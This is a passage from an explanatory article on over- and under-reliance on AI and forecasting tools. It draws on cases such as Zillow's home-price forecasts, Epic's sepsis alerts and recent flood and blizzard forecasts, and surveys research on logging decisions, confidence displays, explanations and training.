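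| Ignoring alerts after too many false ones | False alerts pile up, and a correct one gets the same brief glance | Staff dismiss correct alerts as often and as quickly as false ones |
| Dismissing a correct output | The tool is right, but the user doubts it because of its reputation or because other sources disagree | Logged reasons for overruling it concern the tool in general, not the case at hand |
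| Using a tool outside its tested conditions or purpose | A good record on one task gives the user confidence in another | Nobody can point to a test that covers the present use |

Acting on a wrong output or being reassured by a missing alert is over-reliance, and so is most use of a model outside the conditions it was tested in. Ignoring alerts or dismissing correct output is usually under-reliance. One event can involve both, because a forecaster who follows the wrong model may have dismissed a better one.

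### Acting on a wrong output

Both happened in the Nashville flood of May 2010, long before AI forecasts were common. Insurance Journal (2011) summarises the National Weather Service's own review. River forecasters used a model that relied on late and inaccurate information from the US Army Corps of Engineers, although they had two others that predicted the Cumberland River's level more accurately. They kept using it after observations on the ground had contradicted it, and did not warn of major flooding in Nashville until it had happened. The floods killed 22 people around the state, though a better river forecast would not necessarily have saved all of them.

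A supervisor can look for this error by plotting new measurements against the forecast. An unbiased model with independent errors would forecast too low five times in a row only about 3% of the time. River forecasts made a few hours apart tend to share errors, so a run of five is weaker evidence of bias than that. It is still a good reason to ask why the desk hasn't switched models or corrected the forecast.

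Planners have to wait longer for such evidence and may commit a lot of money in the meantime. In 2018, the property website Zillow began buying homes to renovate and resell. Zillow (2021) said on its third-quarter earnings call that the plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even, but it made 5.76% in the second quarter and by November expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that would be a gain of about $23,000 and then a loss of $20,000–28,000, when the plan allowed for only $8,000 either way.

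In its results statement for the same quarter, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It took a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and predicted another $240–265 million in losses. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

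That explains the forecast error, but deciding to rely on the forecasts was a separate mistake. An estimate that is 5% too high does little harm on a website where people look up what their home might be worth, but much more when the company uses such estimates to buy thousands of homes on a 2% margin. Zillow had tested the plan in simulations based on past prices, and Barton admitted that these had not allowed for swings like those of 2020 and 2021.

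A company that buys homes based on a forecast also tends to end up with the ones the forecast overvalued. Suppose its offers are 5% too high for 50 homes and 5% too low for another 50. If 15 owners accept the high offers and only 5 accept the low ones, the company overpays by an average of 2.5% on the homes it buys. That would exceed Zillow's 2% tolerance, even though a test on all 100 homes would show an average error of zero. Zillow said that it bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, so this selection effect could have been strong, although the company did not give it as a cause.

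Managers may also have changed the algorithm's figures before acting on them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes investors' allegations without ruling on whether they are true. The investors allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under "Project Ketchup", an effort to help Zillow catch up with competitors. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. A 7% increase is as large as the worst loss Zillow expected per home, so if the allegation is true, some of those losses could have occurred even with accurate forecasts.

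Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The case was about what the company told investors, so the settlement doesn't show how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the managers.

One warning sign was the growing stock of unsold homes. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A shortage of renovation workers was also delaying sales, so the backlog alone doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. But the delays made the forecasts less dependable, because a home that takes nine months to sell needs a price forecast further ahead than the three to six months Zillow had planned for.

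Zillow's second-quarter profit was an earlier sign. It was nearly three times the planned tolerance, which meant that prices had already moved much further than the plan allowed for, though in Zillow's favour. A supervisor who investigates only losses would have missed this sign.

### When no alert comes

A tool that sends alerts can also mislead by not sending one. A missed alert can be dangerous in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an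 alert.

The best-known outside test is a 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Its main results were a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, as cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a typical rate for a large teaching hospital, the model would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis, so nearly one patient in five would have an alert.

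In this example, the chance of sepsis is about 6% for patients without an alert, only slightly lower than the 7% for all patients. A nurse who knew only that the hospital had a sepsis alarm might reasonably feel more reassured than that when it didn't go off. The test measured how often the model missed sepsis, but not how often staff delayed treatment as a result.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which it adjusts to each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They compared the versions by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, which is 50% for a useless model. This chance was 82–92% for the new version and 65–84% for the old one. With the alert threshold set to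 catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% of the old one's.

The new version still leaves many patients without an alert. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If they are counted as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only 42–54% of all cases. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but a low score in the first hour should not reassure a nurse.

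In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A nurse therefore can't learn much from an improvement in the published results unless she knows which version her hospital runs.

A hospital can check whether staff are treating the absence of an alert as reassurance by looking at patients who developed sepsis without one. If these patients now wait longer for antibiotics than similar patients did before the tool was introduced, staff may be waiting for an alert before acting. Comparing them with patients who did have an alert would be less informative, because the cases a model misses are often harder for doctors to spot too.

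Weather desks run a similar risk with AI models that are too coarse to represent local storms. According to Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods*, AI models failed to predict the flood that struck central Texas on 4 July 2025, while the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a physics-based model, was among the best at predicting the rain. A desk that took the AI models' modest rainfall totals as reassurance would have badly underestimated the danger.

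### Ignoring alerts after too many false ones

A hospital could reduce missed cases by lowering the alert threshold, but that would produce more false alerts. People who receive many false alerts may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue.

The new sepsis model produces enough false alerts for this to be a serious concern. Wong and colleagues found that hospitals would have to handle or suppress 21–35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. At 35 alerts per case, a nurse would have about a one in four chance of checking 50 in a row without finding a case, if alerts were independent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar burden of about 24 false alerts for each true one when every prediction is counted separately.

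The alert burden depends heavily on which alerts count as correct. If an alert counts as correct whenever the patient develops sepsis at any point in their hospital stay, Wong and colleagues' figure falls to 4–8 alerts per case. That may be good enough for putting a patient on a watch list, but it is a poor guide to whom a nurse should see next. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

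Ignoring an alert that is usually false can be reasonable. By the cost-loss rule, an alert with a 3% chance of being right may justify a quick look at the patient's chart but not strong antibiotics. The error is to skip even the quick look. Neither study measured how often staff skipped it, so the studies document the conditions for alert fatigue but not the harm it causes.

A falling response rate to alerts is an ambiguous sign, since staff may have learned which alerts to ignore. If so, they should still respond to most of the correct ones. A supervisor should worry more if responses to correct and false alerts fall together, or if staff close most alerts too quickly to have read them.

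### Dismissing a correct forecast

Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that the physics-based GFS had consistently predicted a major storm before New York's blizzard in February 2026, while newer AI models were less certain. Many forecasters distrusted the GFS's correct forecast because of the model's past performance and because no other model predicted such severe effects. They waited until Friday afternoon to say that parts of New York might get more than a foot of snow. The city still had some warning, but less time to prepare.

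The doubts had some basis. In the 2025 hurricane season, the GFS's five-day track forecasts missed by about 360 nautical miles on average, compared with 165 for Google DeepMind's model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. That may have hurt the GFS's reputation, but a bad record on hurricanes is weak evidence about snowstorms. Forecasters would have had a better reason for doubt if records showed that the GFS was often wrong when it alone predicted heavy snow. If a desk's log contains only remarks like "the GFS has been bad lately", forecasters are probably judging the model by its reputation.

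Forecasters can resist AI forecasts in the same way. For example, the National Hurricane Center took time to move its forecast track for Hurricane Isaias towards DeepMind's more accurate one. In both cases, the forecasters had to decide before they could know which model was right.

The Texas flood was much deadlier, and there is an official review of it. The day before, some models showed that 10 or even 20 inches of rain were possible in parts of central Texas, while the National Weather Service predicted about half as much for the wettest places, according to the Daily Herald's *Some weather models predicted the Texas floods*. The models were apparently conventional, not AI.

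The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) examined staffing, coordination, forecasting and flood alerts. According to Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026), the review found that one community received a timely warning, while another just downstream had dangerously little notice. A regional rainfall forecast can't easily explain that difference. Some of the trouble probably arose later, when staff decided whom to warn and when, so better use of the models might not have prevented it.

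Members of the public can also dismiss a forecast that forecasters rightly relied on. In a Met Office survey of about 6,000 UK adults, 87.7% were confident in physics-based weather prediction but only 49.4% in machine-learned prediction, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*. Only 30% were "very confident" in physics-based prediction, and 11% in machine-learned prediction. In the Met Office's own summary, which uses different measures, about 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with AI forecasts.

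The survey measures people's attitudes to AI forecasts, not whether they use them, and most respondents had little or no experience of them. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about 45% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with 78% for physics-based ones. About a fifth said they didn't know. Excluding them, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, so part of the gap reflects unfamiliarity rather than distrust.

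How people respond to a warning is better evidence of reliance than their stated confidence. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those took action. Similar figures for a warning based mainly on an AI model would show whether the gap in confidence affects behaviour.

### Using a tool outside its tests

Good results in one setting can lead people to rely on a tool in another where it works badly. In outside evaluations, Epic's first sepsis model scored from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83% on the measure Wong and colleagues used. A hospital that adopted the model after reading only the best evaluation could have ended up with an alarm no better than chance.

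Local adjustment has not removed the problem. The second version did better in the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than in the two specialist centres, where patients tended to have more complicated illnesses. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and its staff might have taken the drop in alerts as a good sign.

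A supervisor can notice some mismatches before any outcomes are known. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that catching 60% of cases meant flagging about 19% of patients at Michigan but only 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. If a hospital expects 5% and its new tool flags 19% in the first week, either its patients differ from those in the test or something is wrong with the data. However, a tool can flag the expected number of patients and still pick the wrong ones.

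The same error occurs when the task changes but the place doesn't. In 2025, a forecaster who trusted ECMWF's AI model on hurricane winds because it was good at tracks could have badly underestimated a storm. Fire crews have used planning maps to choose containment lines in weather the maps didn't account for. A flood centre would take a similar risk by relying on Google's river model for 100-year floods, most of which the model missed even under its developers' scoring rules. The simplest check is to ask whoever is using the tool for a test that covers this place, lead time and kind of decision.

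### Why the outcome is a poor guide

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known, makes misplaced reliance harder to identify. The warning signs look obvious after a bad outcome, and the decision to follow or ignore the tool looks careless. People rarely ask whether a decision was sound when it turned out well.

Suppose a desk follows its forecasting tool 100 times. Reliance is warranted in 90 of these cases, and 80% of those decisions turn out well. It is unwarranted in the other 10, and half of those decisions turn out well.

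| | Turned out well | Turned out badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance warranted | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Reliance unwarranted | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A supervisor who blamed the forecaster for every bad outcome would be wrong in 18 of 23 cases. One who looked only at bad outcomes would also miss half of the unwarranted decisions. A bad outcome raises the chance that reliance was unwarranted from 10% to about 22%, which is a reason to review the decision but not enough to conclude that it was unwarranted.

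Hurricane Imelda in 2025 shows how a reasonable decision can look unnecessary afterwards. South Carolina's governor declared a state of emergency before the storm turned away from the coast, as FITSNews reported. DeepMind's model did very well on Imelda's track overall, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. That doesn't show the governor should have waited, because before Imelda had fully formed, the models had great difficulty predicting whether it would approach the coast or head out to sea. If being caught unprepared would have been much worse than preparing unnecessarily, even a modest chance of landfall justified the declaration.

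Good outcomes can hide a bad habit for much longer. At Michigan, 87% of the new sepsis model's alerts were false at the threshold Wong and colleagues used. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would seem right almost nine times out of ten, and might go weeks before ignoring a patient who needed help.

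## Reviewing past decisions and correcting reliance

It is hard to tell from single cases whether someone habitually dismisses alerts or follows a tool too readily. These habits show up when a reviewer compares each person's first judgment, the tool's prediction and the outcome across a few months of decisions. A forecast office can do this in a spreadsheet, as long as staff fill in most of it before they know the outcome.

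### What to log, and how to read it

For each decision, the office needs:

- the forecaster's own judgement before she opened the tool
- the tool's output, its version and the age of its inputs
- her final decision, with a few words on why
- the minutes she had left, and how many other storms she was watching
- the type of storm and the lead time
- the outcome, which a colleague adds later

Without the first entry, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the tool or deferred to it. Writing it down at the time also guards against hindsight bias. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied people who worked with several AI agents and learned the results late, and they describe how those people assigned blame as biased.

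The log should also include quiet evenings, because an office that records only warnings and missed storms loses every case in which the forecaster or the tool correctly expected nothing. Outcomes are harder to interpret in hospitals. A warning has no effect on whether hail falls, but prompt treatment after a correct alert may prevent sepsis and make the alert look false.

Every few months, someone can calculate the two reliance rates separately for each type of storm, lead time and amount of time available. The earlier set of 100 warning decisions shows why separating them matters. The forecaster and the AI disagreed in 40 cases, 8 of which were storms at night. Suppose she made the following decisions in those 40 cases.

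| | Night storms | Other storms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| AI right, and she switched | 2 of 2 | 16 of 28 | 18 of 30 |
| She was right, and kept her answer | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 |
| How often she followed the AI | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| How often the AI was right | 25% | 88% | 75% |

The forecaster over-relies on the AI at night, when it is usually wrong in these disagreements, and under-relies on it the rest of the time. The overall rates of 0.6 and 0.7 combine the two periods, which makes her look a little stubborn. If her supervisor simply told her to trust the tool more, her night forecasts would probably get worse.

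She would gain far more by correcting her under-reliance on the AI than her over-reliance. She would get eight more cases right if she always followed the AI on the other storms. Always keeping her own view at night would gain her only one, because she would also lose the two cases where she was right to switch to the AI's forecast.

### Small samples and replayed storms

The night column is weak evidence. If she kept her answer in 3 of 6 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the office would need about 96 night storms on which she was right and the AI was wrong. If the 100 decisions cover one season, collecting that many would take 16 seasons, and the tool would have changed several times by then.

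Splitting the log too finely creates false alarms. Five storm types, three lead times and two levels of workload make 30 groups. If each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, and the groups are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. A low rate in one group is therefore a reason to collect more cases before deciding whether to retrain anyone.

Replaying past storms is the quickest way to get more cases. The office could take 40 archived night storms that the developers kept out of the training data and have ten forecasters work through them under a time limit. That would produce 400 decisions in a few afternoons. The office would learn a lot about the forecasters but less about the tool, since all the decisions concern the same 40 storms.

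Forecasters remember famous storms, so the organiser should remove dates and place names. Storms that the tool got wrong are scarce in the log, but if the organiser picks mostly those, forecasters will soon notice and start to doubt everything the tool shows them. A mix closer to a normal season avoids this. Because nobody gets hurt in a replay, the results are better for comparing situations than for predicting how people will behave on a live shift.

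### Reviewing a plan before its outcome is known

A planner who sizes a flood defence this year may retire before a flood tests it. She can't calculate reliance rates without outcomes, but she can review how she reached the decision. She can check whether she made her own estimate before seeing the model's, which assumptions would change the design if they were wrong, whether anyone tested them, and what new evidence would justify reconsidering the decision. If she writes down the answers when she commits the money, her successors can judge the decision by what she knew at the time.

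She can also check how the model performed on data not used to train it. In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) built a simpler model that imitates a machine-learning model of river flow and explains each high flow using six patterns, such as delayed snowmelt or a flash flood. They trained it on data from 2001–2014 and tested it on data from 2018–2020, in 5,203 river basins. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency in the test years was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a less interpretable alternative.

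The score measures agreement with the original model's predictions, not with the rivers' actual behavior, so a planner could read a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction. Three years that closely follow the training period are also an easy test for a structure meant to last until 2100. Withholding the wettest or hottest years and seeing how quickly the errors grow would be more informative.

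Pooling sites can bring some outcomes forward. An agency with 50 defences, each designed on the assumption of a 1% annual chance of a certain flood, should see about five such floods in ten years. If the assumption is right and the sites flood independently, ten or more would occur only about 3% of the time. (One large storm can flood several sites at once, so real evidence would be weaker.)

### Following too seldom, or in the wrong cases

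The two reliance rates count errors without showing how much they lowered the forecaster's score or whether she could have avoided them. The framework by Guo and colleagues, introduced earlier, separates what she loses by following the AI too often or too seldom (reliance loss) from what she loses by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The benchmark is the score of an ideal judge, and the restricted benchmark is that judge's score when following the AI only as often as she did. To compare experiments on different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and a baseline. The baseline, 80 here, is the score from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher.

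The benchmark is hard to estimate because no two storms are identical. One method treats every storm as unique, which in effect gives the rational person hindsight and makes the benchmark too high. Another groups similar storms and ignores differences within each group, which makes the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues calculated both. In the table, the first column repeats the earlier figures for the 100 cases, and the second shows the figures when storms are grouped only into night and other.

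| | With hindsight | Night and other storms |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90 | 84 |
| Restricted benchmark (follows the AI 21 times) | 81 | 75.75 |
| Her score | 75 | 75 |
| Cases lost by following too seldom | 9 | 8.25 |
| Cases lost by following in the wrong cases | 6 | 0.75 |

The second column probably understates her discrimination loss, since she could see more than whether it was dark. But following the tool too seldom accounts for a larger loss in both columns, so the office should start by showing her how often the tool is right.

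A review that looks only at how often people followed the AI can lead to the wrong remedy. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice, and their results suggested that they relied on it too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and advice to be more sceptical in general would not have fixed that.

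The framework can also show that there is little to gain from combining human and AI judgments. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the benchmark performed barely better than always following the AI. An office that finds a similar result in its own log should make the tool the default and spend its training budget elsewhere.

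A supervisor can still calculate the rates in minutes and explain them to staff, while the framework takes more data and work. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit someone who averages forecasts of 10% and 40%. Guo and colleagues admit that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

### Showing the tool's confidence

A tool's displayed confidence takes almost no time to read, but it mostly changes how often people follow the tool, without making them better at choosing when to follow it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted confident advice more readily than unconfident advice, yet their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so their own judgment was no better when its confidence was low.

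Newer experiments are little more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer as well as its advice got 60.5% right, not significantly more than those who saw only its answer. On logic questions, they got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

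Some ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty may do harm. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word in a language model's answer made people agree with it more but did not help them detect errors. A more structured display led them to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although they gave its predictions too little weight overall. A forecaster who sees a confident prediction might likewise skip the only check she has time for.

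An uncertain AI can also make people less accurate than they would be without it. A researcher told MIT IDE in an interview that this happened in a study of chest X-rays, where people treated the AI's reading as separate evidence although it came from the same image they were looking at.

Users also need to know what to do with the information. One planner interviewed for *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A hail desk uses its warning threshold to turn a calibrated probability directly into a decision.

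### Explaining the advice

Explanations sometimes improve people's decisions, but sometimes they only make people more confident. Cohen and colleagues separated the two effects by having 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, stayed at about 3.6 when they saw the AI's answer and rose to 3.8 with the explanation. An office that measured only its staff's confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved their decisions.

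The logic questions gave the opposite result. People who read a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, higher than the group that saw only the answer (48.5%) and the AI alone (60%). When the advice was wrong, they rejected it and found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without an explanation. This is probably because readers can check an argument against the text of the question more easily than they can verify a description of a visual pattern. Many forecasting tools work from maps and radar images, so the puzzle result may apply better to a hail desk.

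Choosing explanations to suit the user's current trust in the AI seems promising. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after every case. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers then showed doctors and laypeople reasons to doubt the advice when trust was high, and reasons to accept it when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%.

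People's decisions changed as well as their ratings. But the method relies on people reporting their trust after each case, and attempts to infer trust from their behaviour were not accurate enough. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, which forecasters seldom do.

Explanations take time to read, and time pressure can remove their benefit. In Haduong and Smith's experiment with hotel reviews, written explanations from a language model raised both reliance rates, but a 30-second limit cancelled the gain.

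Forecasters in South Korea raised the same concern about an interface made for them. For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) held 16 meetings with the national meteorological institute and three consultations with outside experts to find out what forecasters wanted from a model that predicts rain one to six hours ahead. In response to three requests, they built separate panels that show how well the model does in each type of rainfall, which parts of the radar image influenced its prediction, and how confident it is.

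Four forecasters tried the prototypes and rated the versions with explanations as more trustworthy than the one without. But they found the panel on the model's reasoning hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use it or the confidence panel in practice because they often have to decide quickly. Kim and colleagues had already reduced the confidence panel's average calibration error at six hours from 32 percentage points to 0.3.

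The panel on rainfall types fared better, and a forecaster can learn most of its content before a shift. That fits what NWS forecasters said they wanted to know. But Kim and colleagues measured only opinions, so it is unclear whether any panel would have changed a forecast. Explanations don't always change opinions either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people reported nearly identical confidence and reliance with two kinds of explanation or none.

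### Requiring a first judgement or a pause

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient three times out of four.

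Some participants immediately saw the AI's advice and an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These last three versions had similar results, and the table combines them.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
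| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think replaced some of their over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance. They followed bad advice less often, though they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

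Later work found the same limitation. Srinivasan and Thomason's forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. They found that answering before seeing the advice brought overall reliance closer to the ideal but did not help people pick the right cases in which to rely on the advice. The method therefore suits an office that finds over-reliance in its log. It could make things worse for the forecaster in the 100-case example, except at night.

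A busy desk may not have time for the delay. Thirty seconds is a small part of ten minutes, but for six storms it adds up to three minutes. Staff use the time better by making a first judgement than by waiting idly, and they have to log one anyway. Some may resent the extra step. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to dislike the designs that protected them best from bad advice, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

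### Teaching people where the tool fails

Training takes no time during a shift, which makes it attractive for operational users, but it works only if the tool's mistakes follow a pattern simple enough to remember. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

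In the 40 disagreements, night storms cover 6 of the AI's 10 errors, or 60%, with an error ratio of 6/2, or 3. The ratio for other storms is 4/28, or 0.14. If the pattern held up in replayed cases, it would be well worth teaching. (A full check would include the cases where forecaster and AI agreed.)

As AI tools improve, users may have fewer patterns of error to learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a language model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5, an older model, had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were scattered, so no short list of warnings would have covered them. Both models are now well out of date.

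In their user study, teaching these patterns helped people predict when the model would fail, but did not raise the combined accuracy of people and model. Someone can know the tool is about to be wrong without knowing the right answer. A forecaster who learns that the hail tool fails at night needs another source at night, such as a better radar product or a colleague who knows those storms.

Training that shows only failures could also lead people to stop using the tool altogether. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI to make diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used it less when they saw more errors, and errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Trainers should therefore show successes as well as failures, in about the proportion forecasters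 will see on shift.

### Alerts that ask for attention

An alert can recommend an action to a forecaster ("warn the county now") or only show where to look ("check this storm"). Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, who call these action signals and attention signals, compared them in full games of chess. The roughly 300 players came from 55 countries, and 36 had master titles. At critical moments, the AI either showed the best move, only flagged the moment as important, or gave no help.

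Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals also improved the moves that followed. An attention signal alone gave strong players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, but gave weaker players less.

The study measured decisions rather than opinions, and its finding about later moves matters for forecasters who handle one storm after another. An experienced forecaster with ten minutes left would probably do better with an attention signal, which prompts her to check the radar without giving her a number to anchor on. This takes time because she still has to work out the answer. With one minute left, a recommended action from a tool with a good record is more useful.

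Chess programs are almost never wrong about a move, so the experiment can't show how people respond to bad recommendations. On a hail desk, an action signal would sometimes be wrong, and an attention signal would sometimes point the forecaster to a harmless storm while a dangerous one developed elsewhere. To check for the after-effect seen in the chess players, the desk could use its log to compare decisions made just after an action signal with decisions on similar storms when there was no signal.
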